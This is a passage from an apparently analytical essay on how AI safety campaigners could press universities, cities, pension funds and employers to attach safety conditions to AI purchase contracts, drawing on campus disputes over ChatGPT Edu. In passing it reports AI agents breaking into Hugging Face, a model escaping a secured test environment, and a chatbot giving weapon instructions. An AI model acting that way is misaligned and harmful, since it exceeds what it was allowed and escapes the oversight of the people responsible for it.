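Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers did not want to build to the LEED standard until local architects and contractors understood it, and those professionals had little reason to train until someone was building. City projects gave the professionals guaranteed work. About nine more professionals a year earned LEED accreditation in adopting cities than in the matched ones, although this estimate is only weakly significant. The policies' effect was not larger in greener cities, which suggests that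 they did not work by publicizing LEED.

AI safety may have a similar deadlock. Auditing firms have little reason to train people to inspect frontier AI developers until those developers have to accept inspections, and the developers can object that there are too few qualified inspectors. A few large public contracts that required an audit could give the firms a reason to start training inspectors.

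But private customers had reasons to follow governments' lead in construction that they may not have in AI. Simcoe and Toffel cite several studies in which certified buildings earned rents 3 to 5 percent higher. A company that buys a carefully tested model gets no such premium, though it may be less likely to suffer an accident. Governments also paid for about a quarter of all maintenance and repair construction in the United States, and their share of AI purchases is probably much smaller. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings to markets where the government's share is small or the buyer gains little directly.

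Simcoe and Toffel also did not measure whether the buildings became cleaner. A developer who registers for LEED only declares an intention to seek certification, and LEED gives points for design features more than for energy saved. Public buyers can also lock a market into the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel consider this danger greater if companies wrote the standard to prevent regulation.

### What AI safety would need

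Climate campaigners could use simple measures, such as a steel mill's emissions per ton or whether a bus burns fuel. No single number measures the risk from a frontier AI developer. Tests can show how often a model succeeds at a hacking task, but a high score may only mean that the model is capable, and is little evidence of how well the developer protects it. (AI's energy use is easier to measure, and a handbook on greener AI purchasing already exists.) Buyers could instead check what the developer does, such as whether it tested a model before release or how many days it took to report an incident. LEED works in much the same way and shares the weakness of this approach, which is that a developer could do everything on the list and still release a dangerous model.

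The campaigners could also use existing standards. LEED dates from 1998, and international rules for product declarations and an industry that verified them existed before California set its limits. In AI safety, some published codes and tests could serve as a starting point, and outside experts examine some models, but no established profession checks every frontier AI developer against the same rules. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so two companies can both keep their promises while doing quite different things. California avoided this problem by accepting only declarations made under the same product rules. Those rules last about five years, but AI developers replace their models far more often.

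Most suppliers could also comply cheaply. A mill at or below the industry average only had to document its emissions, and the extra design and paperwork for LEED cost about $30,000 on a typical project, not counting any more expensive materials. An AI condition would cost developers about as little if it required them to publish the results of tests they already run, but far more if it required them to hold back a finished model. A developer that already met the cheaper condition might even support it, as Gerdau Steel came to support Buy Clean. Buyers could then tighten the condition every year or two, but they would have to follow through. California, for example, left all its limits for structural steel unchanged at the first review, and the next update is not due until 2028.

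## What campaigners have tried with AI buyers so far

AI safety groups have mostly pressured developers and governments. The campaigns aimed at institutional buyers came from professors, other university staff and students, who objected mainly to chatbots' effects on teaching, jobs and privacy. None is known to have ended a contract, though one was followed by a delay and a change of terms.

### Protests and watchdog campaigns

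PauseAI, which began in 2023, has groups in 17 countries. Its members protest, lobby politicians and run local chapters. Early in 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a newer group. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

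The protesters directed their demands at developers and governments. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. The organizer of a July march in San Francisco wanted an international agreement to stop training more powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*. In October, protesters around the United States called for an AI freeze and for regulation by Congress (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026).

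Since at least 2023, some people in AI safety have wanted to copy animal welfare groups, which had won about 3,000 policies from food companies in ten years, including promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The groups' paid staff worked on one company at a time, starting with friendly meetings and turning to bad publicity if the company refused. AI safety had research institutes that advised the industry and protest groups that opposed it, but hardly anyone campaigning company by company in this way.

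Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, founded the Midas Project. Its first major campaign asked Cognition, the startup behind the autonomous coding agent Devin, to publish a policy on testing its products for danger, as nearly all the leading AI companies had done. Supporters could sign a petition, post on social media, or email and call people with influence over the company. When a reader objected that the companies training the underlying models mattered more, Johnston largely agreed. But he wanted to start with a company too small to ignore a campaign, as animal advocates had started with local restaurants before taking on McDonald's.

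Another reader doubted that publicity could move a company that sells to other businesses. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with such companies, specifically the caterers that serve institutions. A caterer has few customers, so it has good reason to fear that a hospital or university will move a multimillion-dollar contract to a competitor with higher standards. He thought the same might be true of technology companies. Johnston, the founder of an AI campaign group, had therefore already described the basic threat behind a joint condition, at least for one buyer at a time.

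The group has since relied on publicity. It produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business, and collected more than 10,000 signatures on a letter asking the company to be open about its restructuring, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model without extra safeguards the company had promised in its safety plan. Fortune (2026) reports a dispute over whether the model was autonomous enough to need those safeguards and whether the plan was ambiguous. A university that made its contract depend on a developer's safety framework could end up in the same dispute.

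This work also carries legal risk. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics, including Johnston's group, as Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* discusses.

A search of news coverage, campaign pages and the forums where these groups discuss strategy found no case of an AI safety group asking a university, city, pension fund or employer to adopt a safety condition. A group may have approached a purchasing office without announcing it. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, made a proposal on federal contracts, but the US government is a single buyer that writes its own purchasing rules. Campaigners concerned about AI's energy use are further along because they already have the handbook on greener purchasing.

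### California State University

The largest dispute over an AI contract was at California State University, a public system with more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff. In February 2025 it announced it would pay OpenAI $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, the version sold to universities. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes this as a no-bid contract. A university official said OpenAI was the cheapest option, according to CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). Without bidding, there was no request for proposals where anyone could have added a safety requirement. An officer of the student association said the university had not consulted or warned the association.

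In January 2026 Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, and several colleagues launched the Action Network petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*. Its signatories asked the chancellor to let the contract end on June 30 and spend the savings on protecting jobs. Sonoma State, one of the system's campuses, had laid off 46 faculty members and closed six departments. The signatories also argued that the product was an ordinary chatbot, that it made teaching worse and endangered students' mental health, and that faculty should share in decisions about AI.

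By mid-March more than 3,000 people had signed the petition, including over 1,600 faculty, students and alumni, according to organizers' data in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). AcademicJobs' *US Faculty Opposition to OpenAI Deals Escalates in Higher Education* later put the total at 3,385. The petition had been running since January, but more than 250 of the faculty, students and alumni, about one in six of those who had signed by mid-March, did so in the two days after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon became public.

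Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract anyway in May, for three years at $13 million a year (Piedmont Exedra's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*). That is about 15 percent more than the roughly $11.3 million a year it paid under the first contract.

The petitioners were in a weak position. Well under 1 percent of the university's students and employees signed, while 84 percent of students who answered a university survey said they used ChatGPT. In the same survey, 52 percent of faculty said AI had harmed their teaching, but 64 percent of all respondents said it had improved their learning experience. Canceling would not have saved many jobs either, since $13 million is less than a tenth of the $144 million the system had to cut from its budget.

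They may still have influenced how the university uses the product. When it announced the renewal, the administration promised more training and clearer guidance, which student leaders had also asked for. The faculty union is separately seeking, in its contract talks, a right to refuse new technology in the classroom, rules on data and protection against replacement by AI. AcademicJobs reports that the union's legal complaints forced the university to hold talks, but an AI safety group has no legal right to bargain with the university.

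The American Association of University Professors, which represents tens of thousands of faculty, has also drafted sample contract language on AI for its members, according to Mills Rodrigo. Of the terms proposed in these disputes, this language comes closest to a joint condition that many campuses could share. But it deals with job losses and harm to learning, and members would probably use it to negotiate working conditions with their employers.

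### University of Colorado

Critics got further at the University of Colorado, which announced a ChatGPT Edu contract for its four campuses on February 11, 2026. The first year cost about $2 million for 100,000 users. An open letter against the deal collected about 800 signatures, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Aaron Gluck, a doctoral student researching machine learning in education, helped write the letter and said he was not necessarily against AI. The signatories wanted stricter limits on how OpenAI could use data, audits that students and faculty could check, and proper training (Government Technology's *CU Boulder Community Raises Concerns Over ChatGPT Edu Deal*).

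On March 19 the university postponed student access from March 31 to August 14 at the earliest. Faculty and staff got access in the spring as planned. According to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026), the university said it acted at the request of its Faculty Council, which represents professors across the system. The letter may have encouraged the council to ask, but Government Technology's count of more than 700 signatures dates from March 31, almost two weeks after the decision, so it doesn't show how many people had signed by then.

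The university also got OpenAI to amend the contract that day. Faith Boninger, a Boulder researcher who studies schools' technology contracts, told a faculty meeting in April that the original terms had let OpenAI use student data for commercial purposes once it had removed names. The new terms refer instead to federal student privacy law, under which a supplier can count as a "school official" and see records without a student's consent if the school controls how the supplier uses them. According to the Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026), Boninger argued that the new terms allowed much the same use as before, because the university could not control a company whose internal policies it could not see. Campaigners got a signed contract changed within about five weeks, but Boninger, who was on their side, thought the change made little difference.

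The delay probably cost OpenAI no money. The assembly's chair said the contract year had started in January, so students would miss more than seven months of it, and no account of the amendment mentions a refund. OpenAI did lose some time in which students might have come to depend on its product.

In a survey before the April meeting, 82 percent of the faculty who responded had major problems with the contract, but only 49 percent thought it was against the university's interest. Critics are more likely to answer such a survey, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole faculty. But the gap between them suggests that many of those who objected would have accepted a better contract. A campaign to attach a condition to the contract could appeal to these people more easily than a campaign to cancel it.

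One speaker, Meghan Van Portfliet of the business school, came close to proposing such a condition. She said OpenAI had broken its public ethical commitments for commercial reasons, and she asked the university to check whether an AI supplier follows the university's values before offering that supplier's tools to students. Her main concern was energy and water use, but the same check could cover how a developer tests its models.

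The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Synthesis of OpenAI Contract Comments* recommends not renewing the contract and working with other universities to develop their own AI tool for higher education. Faculty were evidently willing to act jointly with other institutions, though they wanted to replace the developers rather than set terms for them. Boulder Reporting Lab describes the contract as a three-year agreement, but the assembly's chair said it was for one year, after which each campus could renew or amend it. If he is right, each campus will decide separately, with less money to spend than the whole system had.

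### Edinburgh and the University of California

In March 2026, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking the University of Edinburgh not to continue with OpenAI when its contract ended, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* (2026). Staff argued that the university was breaking its own rules because OpenAI did not fit its principles on AI and procurement. For example, university policy calls for supply chains with targets for reducing carbon emissions, and the signatories said that OpenAI's heavy energy use conflicted with this. They also cited data breaches, bias, the pay of content moderators, a poor record on transparency, the company's agreement with the Pentagon, and lawsuits over deaths.

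Most of these complaints are about OpenAI's conduct as a company, so of the four campaigns, the letter came closest to asking for a condition on how the developer behaves. It also gave the university a reason that a purchasing officer could use, because the rule already existed. OpenAI called the claims misleading. The university promised to discuss the concerns with the people who wrote the letter and to take the matter to its governance groups.

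The University of California had more warning of the danger from frontier AI than the other buyers. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by failing to secure the models behind the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, the university announced that it would buy ChatGPT for its ten campuses. The Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026) gives the price as $1.2 million a year, less than a tenth of what Cal State pays, with extra charges for the more advanced models.

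The university's Academic Council, a body of faculty leaders, had learned of the plan on October 21 and asked for a delay on October 30. It said it did not oppose AI. According to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), the administration told the faculty senate its final decision one hour before the announcement. The senate's chair, Susannah Scott, wrote the next day that professors disagreed about the deal but were united in objecting to how the university made it. Professors also worried that it would encourage students to use AI in coursework before there were ethical guidelines (KALW's *UC’s agreement with OpenAI prompts faculty concerns over ChatGPT* (2026)).

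None of the faculty leaders' objections reported in the press were about OpenAI's security or testing. The university was already thinking about the subject. The day before the announcement, its regents had approved a request to the state for $200 million to start an institute that would, among other things, test advanced AI models for safety. Its chief information officer said the contract was supposed to give the university legal recourse if OpenAI caused harm. Such recourse is useful to the university, but it is much weaker than a duty on OpenAI to prevent the harm.

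### What the objections were about

The table lists the grounds critics gave in the campaigns' own texts, at the Colorado faculty meeting and in the press. A dash means the ground appears in none of these.

| Ground | Cal State | Colorado | Edinburgh | University of California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Jobs | Yes | One speaker | One signatory | – |
| Teaching and learning | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
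| Privacy or data security | Union | Yes | Yes | – |
| Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Harm to users | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Military work | Some signatories | One speaker | Yes | – |
| Lack of consultation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Severe risk from frontier AI | – | – | – | – |

The complaint closest to the last row came from a Colorado student, who said ChatGPT had given him instructions for making napalm and a bomb within about five minutes. But he was criticizing the safeguards on the product the university had bought, not how OpenAI develops more powerful models.

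Timing explains part of this. At Cal State, Colorado and Edinburgh, critics spoke out before July, when the Hugging Face attack made headlines. But the University of California's Academic Council wrote its letter three months after the attack, and its reported concerns were still about consultation and teaching.

Faculty bodies also tend to object on matters where the rules give them a say. At Colorado, a computer scientist argued that the contract violated a regents' law that leaves teaching and curriculum to the faculty. No such law gives professors authority over how OpenAI secures its models. An AI safety group hoping to work through a faculty senate would probably have to connect its concerns to something the senate already controls, or look for its first supporters elsewhere in the university.

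University leaders had a good answer to demands for cancellation. They said students would keep using chatbots, but those who could not pay would have only the free versions, which have weaker privacy protection. Two professors at California State University, Chico, made the same argument in print. The argument is much weaker against a demand that universities set conditions for developers, because a university can keep providing the service as long as some developer meets its conditions.

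Complaints about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon show that buyers and users can care about a developer's conduct even when it doesn't affect the product they use. News of that work prompted a burst of signatures at Cal State. At Colorado, an engineering professor said he would not have chosen OpenAI, and contrasted it with Anthropic, which had refused the military's terms.

The same news helped QuitGPT, a consumer boycott that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Farrant reports in *Cancel ChatGPT* that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action by early March 2026. That figure includes anyone who shared a boycott message or signed up on the website, so the number who stopped paying could be far smaller. The campaign recommends Claude and Gemini as well as several privacy-focused services, so some people who left OpenAI will have gone to another frontier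 AI developer. Switching to a rival suits a protest over one company's military contract, but it would do less for AI safety unless the rival had better safety practices, which QuitGPT did not ask users to compare.

### Why AI safety groups have left buyers alone

Lack of staff and money is the obvious explanation. The Verge describes Johnston as The Midas Project's only employee. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of the field. Gates isn't neutral, having founded such a group and written the piece to raise funds for others. But Rethink Priorities commissioned a review of 77 organizations, which concluded that too few people work on turning safety proposals into usable legal clauses and getting someone to adopt them. A purchasing campaign needs the same skills.

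Money cannot be the whole explanation, because the university campaigns had very little. Kenney and a colleague handled press inquiries about the Cal State petition from a Gmail account. At its peak, PauseAI had hundreds of new volunteers a week, some of whom presumably work or study at institutions that buy AI. Volunteers could start a campaign at one university, as students did with the sportswear campaign, but drafting a joint condition and checking compliance would later require permanent staff.

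Most AI safety groups also think laws matter more than corporate campaigns. Johnston called regulation the most promising answer and presented corporate campaigns as something to do while governments were slow. This order of priorities is reasonable, but it does not explain why the groups march to developers' offices rather than organize buyers, since developers cannot pass laws either.

A better explanation is that campaigners' demands are hard to write into a contract. A university cannot secure a worldwide pause in AI development through a contract with one company. If it asked OpenAI to pause alone, OpenAI could reply that its competitors would overtake it. The university could ask for something smaller, such as an outside audit, but the contract would have to specify who does the audit, which models it covers and what counts as passing. Animal welfare groups could ask a company to meet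 a published standard for hens, but when Johnston started his group, he wrote that nobody yet knew which AI safeguards would be most useful.

Many activists also distrust partial measures. When it launched, The Midas Project observed that most activism either dismissed companies' safety policies as a cover for business as usual or demanded a global halt. The distrust has some basis. Martha Lincoln, the other professor behind the Cal State petition, complained that by offering ChatGPT to everyone the university implied that it was "fine and safe to use". A university that announced it had checked OpenAI's safety practices would imply more strongly that ChatGPT was safe, and OpenAI could quote the announcement to lawmakers. Still, activists can want a halt and also work for partial measures. Johnston was a PauseAI volunteer and board member when he launched a group devoted to gradual improvements.

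Urgency may matter as much as any of these. Gates writes that there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that more funding would be useful within weeks rather than months. Someone who believes this will not be attracted to a tactic that took sportswear campaigners 11 years, or to waiting three years for Cal State's next renewal.

These explanations fit different groups. PauseAI has the volunteers, but its main demand is too large for any buyer to write into a contract. The Midas Project wanted a limited change that a buyer could require, and its founder had already seen how much a supplier might fear losing a university. For that group, the shortage of staff is the more convincing explanation, because one person cannot easily investigate OpenAI and also persuade several purchasing offices.

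## Choosing which institutions to approach, and when

A group with one or two employees can approach only a few purchasing offices, so it has to choose carefully. The ideal target spends a lot on frontier AI, has a contract that expires soon, and employs someone with their own reasons for wanting a safety condition. Universities, cities, pension funds and large employers fall short of this ideal in different ways, and a campaign should probably not ask pension funds for a purchasing condition.

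### Universities

Universities mostly buy chatbot seats in bulk. By December 2025 OpenAI had sold more than 700,000 ChatGPT licenses to about 35 of them, according to a Bloomberg review of purchase orders cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Has Sold 700K ChatGPT Licenses to American Colleges*. The true number could be much higher, because private universities' purchasing records aren't readily available.

The price per person varies widely. UC Davis paid $240 a year for each seat until its renewal cut that to $144. Cal State pays $13 million a year for about 533,000 students and employees, or $24 each, and the University of California will pay only a few dollars for each of its hundreds of thousands. A university therefore has less money to withhold than its size suggests. It may also be paying for many people who never log in. Only about 47 percent of Cal State's students and staff had activated their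 accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), so each active account costs about $52, a figure that a finance officer might well ask about when deciding whether to renew.

A senior administrator signs the contract, often before most of the university knows about it. *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, published by the American Association of University Professors and written by the two professors behind the Cal State petition, claims that only two professors and one student had heard of the plan before the chancellor's email. All three sat on an AI committee that the university had not publicized. At the University of California, the president told faculty leaders that the campus chancellors supported the purchase.

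Faculty senates are the most obvious insiders to approach, but their authority covers teaching rather than purchasing, as at Colorado. The University of California's president said the purchase did not establish academic policy, but Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at UCLA, called it "a significant new academic policy masquerading as a procurement issue", the Los Angeles Times reported. If Leazer is right, the senate should have had a say in the purchase.

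Cal State's academic senate also acted late. On November 5, 2026, more than five months after the renewal, it asked the university to use AI for administrative work instead of teaching (Mehta, *Professors urge CSU system to use AI for admin work*). The AAUP wants committees of faculty, staff and students with the power to challenge purchases, but few universities seem to have them. In an AAUP survey of about 500 members, 71 percent said administrators overwhelmingly led decisions on AI (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, *Faculty Demand Voice in AI Decisions*).

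Student governments can reach administrators quickly, but students may want the product. Miguel Craven, a student regent at the University of California, said the OpenAI deal could help those who can't afford the better models.

Unions have legal rights that senates and student governments lack. Cal State's faculty union resolved to seek contract terms on AI in October 2024, four months before the OpenAI announcement. It later filed a charge over the whole AI program, and in January 2026 the state labor board issued a complaint against the university. A settlement conference failed in March, so the case went to a judge, and the university renewed with OpenAI in the meantime. The union mainly wants to protect jobs and academic freedom, but Brian Dolber, who helped write its resolution, also wants faculty to be able to refuse to work with companies that behave unethically in other ways. That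 demand could extend to a developer's safety record, though one union officer said layoffs and other problems had already made AI a lower priority than it should be.

Central IT gets less attention than any of these groups but may be more useful. When the University of Illinois bought 1,000 ChatGPT licenses, its IT staff negotiated the discount and did a full security review covering encryption, data protection and administrative controls, according to the university's *ChatGPT Edu arrives at U of I* (2025). IT staff who already send a developer security questions could add a few about how the developer contains experimental models, without needing a senate vote.

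Universities also have ties to developers that could make them reluctant to join a coalition. When California State University announced its AI program, it said that technology companies were on the advisory board and that it expected to add more. Northeastern's partnership with Anthropic gave 50,000 people access to Claude, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sits on OpenAI's board.

Some universities belonged to a group that campaigned against an AI safety law. In late 2025 the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, ran advertisements against New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimates that the alliance spent $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Its university members included New York University, Cornell,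 Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, as well as the engineering schools at Penn and Yale. The bill the legislature passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, the governor removed that clause and made other changes that favored the companies.

This does not prove that the universities opposed the bill. Field asked them whether they knew about the advertisements, and none answered before publication. The universities may have joined the alliance for its research projects without following its lobbying. But the alliance had told legislators that it represented "academic experts," among others (AI Alliance (2025)). An AI safety group could start by asking a member university whether it agreed with the advertisements. Answering would take little effort, and the response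 would show how the university's administration might react to a larger request.

The AI Alliance warned that the bill might lead companies to end research collaborations with New York universities. A university that set a strict safety condition could also worry about losing these collaborations, as well as about losing its discount and leaving poorer students with weaker tools.

A condition on the developer's conduct gives a university little direct protection. The university would gain more from a condition that gave independent researchers access to test the developer's models, because some of those researchers would be its own. The University of California has an especially good reason to ask for this access because of its proposed testing institute.

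### Cities

Cities buy AI in small amounts from many suppliers, and often not from frontier AI developers. The seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied used AI to communicate with residents, speed up office work, help the police and support official decisions. Five of the seven could not build AI tools themselves. The study does not give their total spending, but one city's trial of a generative AI tool cost $5.

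The cities differed widely in who could approve a purchase. In one, departments such as the police and the schools could buy technology without consulting the IT office, and an IT director said he knew very little about their purchases below a five-figure sum. In another, every employee had to request an IT review before buying new software. A third required a central review even for donated products. A safety condition would have little effect in the first city, since most purchases would never reach anyone responsible for applying it. Activists should therefore find out how a city approves software before they ask its council for a resolution.

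Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff. Such a review can cover free and cheap tools that the purchasing department never sees, so it may be a better place for a safety condition than the tender. But the reviewers need the power to reject a tool, and in some cities they lacked it.

The best insiders are likely to be privacy officers and the IT staff who run these reviews. Only a few cities treated privacy or government surveillance as a priority in judging AI, and their staff asked vendors harder questions. Some of these cities also had laws that gave residents a formal role in reviewing surveillance technology. These are the most promising cities to approach, because campaigners would have both a sympathetic official and an established way to be heard.

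City staff could gain more from a joint condition than university administrators could. City staff who obtained performance figures from vendors often did not know how to interpret them. One privacy specialist asked how she was supposed to know whether a reported accuracy figure was good. Interviewees wanted someone else to vet the products, for example through an independent certificate. They were thinking of the product's performance rather than the developer's conduct, but an audit covering both would spare them work they feel unqualified to do.

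Small cities mainly fear the cost. Several employees described rejecting AI tools as too expensive, and one spoke of being a steward of residents' taxes. Staff in small cities also felt overwhelmed by AI and were less likely to know about the networks that could help them.

The situation is probably worse than the study suggests. Johnson and colleagues found the cities through their own contacts, and seven of the eight they invited took part, so these cities presumably already had some interest in governing AI. The interviews also ended in June 2024, before the federal government opened its discounted OpenAI contract to cities, giving them another way to buy without negotiating.

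### Pension funds

A pension fund needs AI only for its own office staff. Suppose a large fund pays $60 a month for each of its 3,000 employees. It spends about $2.2 million a year on AI, much less than Cal State does. If the same fund manages $300 billion and keeps 2 percent of it in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, that holding is worth $6 billion, almost 2,800 times what the fund spends on AI in a year. Most funds are smaller and have far fewer employees.

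Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to manage money in the interest of the people it belongs to, also limits what the fund can do. US federal law requires trustees of private-sector plans to act solely in the interest of members and their beneficiaries, and only to pay benefits and cover reasonable administrative costs. Trustees must also act as carefully as a prudent person familiar with such matters would. State law governs public funds, and California's constitution states these duties in nearly the same words.

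A pension fund's AI subscription is an administrative cost. Trustees can easily justify a purchasing condition that protects members' records, and probably also one that costs nothing. If the condition forces them to buy a more expensive or weaker tool, they have to explain how members benefit. A large fund owns a small part of almost the whole economy, so an AI disaster would damage its investments. Trustees could cite that risk to justify the condition, but canceling a $2 million subscription would hardly make a disaster less likely. The argument works better for voting the fund's shares, where it has billions invested and a clear duty to protect them.

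Even then, some trustees have little discretion. Since 2023, Florida has required its public funds to invest on financial grounds alone, so a campaigner there would have to argue about investment losses rather than public safety. Shareholder votes may also achieve little at Alphabet, because its founders control a majority of the votes through shares with extra voting rights.

The trustees are at least easy to reach. Members elect six of the 13 board members of CalPERS, California's main public pension fund, and the public can speak at board meetings. The natural person to ask is an elected trustee, who often has union backing. But the fund's chief executive or a deputy probably signs the software contract, and few trustees will have seen it.

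Asking a pension fund to adopt a purchasing condition is therefore a poor use of its influence. The fund could help more by asking the large employers it holds shares in how they choose AI suppliers and whether they check the developer's safety practices, because a board can ignore a protest group's letter more easily than a question from one of the company's larger shareholders.

### Large employers

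Companies buy the widest range of frontier AI, from office chatbots to agents that write software or handle payments, and their bills can be large. If 5,000 programmers each generate two million output tokens a month at OpenAI's list price of $50 per million, the company pays $500,000 a month before discounts, not counting input tokens. That is almost half of what Cal State pays for its whole system.

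The chief information officer or head of purchasing usually signs the contract, after security staff and lawyers have examined the product. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe says in TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* that most users find the leading platforms roughly equivalent, so companies choose on cost, risk and the difficulty of switching. That helps a campaign, because such buyers lose little by favoring the safer developer. But Greenstein also says executives are buying quickly because they fear missing out, and a buyer in a hurry will not want to add another requirement.

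Employers have a clear interest in how an AI agent behaves on their own systems. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) points out that if an agent at a bank moves money without authorization, the bank is answerable. The opinion piece suggests that the largest business customers should agree, within the limits of antitrust law, on minimum requirements for AI vendors: independent test results, evidence after an incident, and the right to suspend a product while the vendor fixes it. These requirements closely resemble a joint condition, but they apply to the product rather than the developer's conduct.

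Lawyers may already be ready to reopen contracts with AI vendors. National Law Review's *For Those About to Agentic, We Salute You!* argues that most vendor agreements do not cover a model that exceeds its instructions or takes data it was never given. It draws this lesson from Anthropic's report that its Mythos model escaped a secured test environment. A company rewriting its standard contract could ask the developer to report such escapes even when no customer's data was involved, and to give notice before weakening its safety framework. Anthropic weakened its own framework in February 2026 by removing its commitment not to train more capable models without proven safeguards.

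So far companies have mostly lowered their own risk from AI without asking anything of developers. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that firms restricted what their own agents could do and reach after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It cites a survey of 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research in which only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Some executives advise buying weaker and cheaper models instead.

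A large buyer can also press its suppliers in public. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter asking the bank's software suppliers to put security first. He wrote that they were rushing out new features at the expense of security, and that so many companies relied on the same few providers that one weakness could spread through the whole financial system. The letter shows that a senior official at a very large buyer may complain, without prompting from activists, about how its suppliers develop their products. But Opet did not make his request a condition of the bank's business, or say which suppliers would lose that business if they carried on as before.

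JPMorgan has since contributed to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with compliance checked by independent auditors. Anthropic also gave JPMorgan, among other organizations, early access to Mythos for defending software. A company with such access might use it to raise concerns privately, or might keep quiet to avoid losing it.

Unions can raise AI in bargaining, but US employers have to negotiate only over pay, hours and working conditions. Staff might win limits on monitoring or replacement by AI, but they would have trouble bringing the security of a developer's model weights into the talks. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

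Companies also fear taking sides. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of Claude. For a firm with federal contracts, a developer chosen for its safety policies could become a political liability. Security staff are therefore better allies than the communications or social responsibility office, because they can present the condition as a matter of ordinary supplier risk.

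### When another company sells the model

Buyers of all four kinds often get a frontier model through a reseller, such as Microsoft with Copilot, and the reseller can promise little about how the developer behaves. The buyer cannot sue the developer for breach of contract, because the developer has promised it nothing. The reseller may also replace one developer's model with another's without its customers noticing.

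A developer also receives less of the buyer's money when its AI is sold inside another company's software. Suppose a city pays $300,000 a year for office software with AI features, and the software company passes 5 percent of that to the developer. If the city cancels, the developer loses $15,000 and probably never learns why, while the city loses its email and word processor.

A city may be unable even to turn off the AI, as six of the 19 interviewees in the city study found. The problem is common in universities too. Nearly 81 percent of respondents to the AAUP's survey said they had to use educational software that contained AI, in some cases even when the AI features were supposedly switched off.

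Cities are probably the most exposed, since so much of their AI comes inside other products. A campaign should start with institutions that have a direct contract with the developer, such as Cal State or the University of California. For the rest, it may be more useful to ask the reseller to set the condition itself, since the reseller is a far larger customer of the developer than any city. That is difficult to ask of a reseller that has invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI.

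### The order of work

Campaigners should begin by getting the institution's contract with its AI supplier. State public-records laws let anyone request one from a public university or city, though the institution may black out what the supplier calls trade secrets. Critics of Cal State's partnership with OpenAI used California's law to obtain internal slides describing it as a "huge branding opp", which showed that the administration cared about publicity. If a city has no contract because staff bought the tool themselves, its purchasing card statements may show what they paid. Records laws do not cover private companies or most private universities, so campaigners there need an insider from the start.

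The contract should show whether the seller is the developer or a reseller, whether the buyer must spend a minimum amount, and whether the buyer can leave early. The most important detail is the date the contract ends or, if it renews automatically, the earlier deadline for the buyer to give notice.

The deadline for influencing a decision comes well before either date. Cal State announced its renewal about five weeks before its first contract ended (Local News Matters, 2026), so the January petition had only about four months to work. The original decision took shape even further ahead, when a Cal State committee recommended in the summer of 2024 that everyone get access to generative AI, about half a year before the university chose OpenAI (The Orion's *Part 2*). The current contract should run until the middle of 2029, so a campaign to change the next one would have to start by late 2028.

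Most US states end their budget year on June 30, and public universities tend to settle contracts in May and June, when students are taking exams or have left. Student campaigners would therefore do better to make their request in the autumn.

Few groups worried about AI will want to wait until 2029, so they should look for contracts that end sooner. If the chair of Boulder's faculty assembly is right that Colorado's contract lasts only a year, it comes up for renewal in January 2027. An institution buying frontier AI for the first time is an even better target, because nobody there depends on it yet. But the opportunity may be brief. The University of California's faculty leaders learned of the OpenAI deal 29 days before it was announced.

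Organizers next need to identify who signs the contract and who can block it, since these may be different people. The chancellor announced Cal State's program, but the chief financial officer wrote to the faculty about the renewal. In a city, a department head may sign while an IT reviewer holds a veto, so a petition addressed to the best-known official can miss both.

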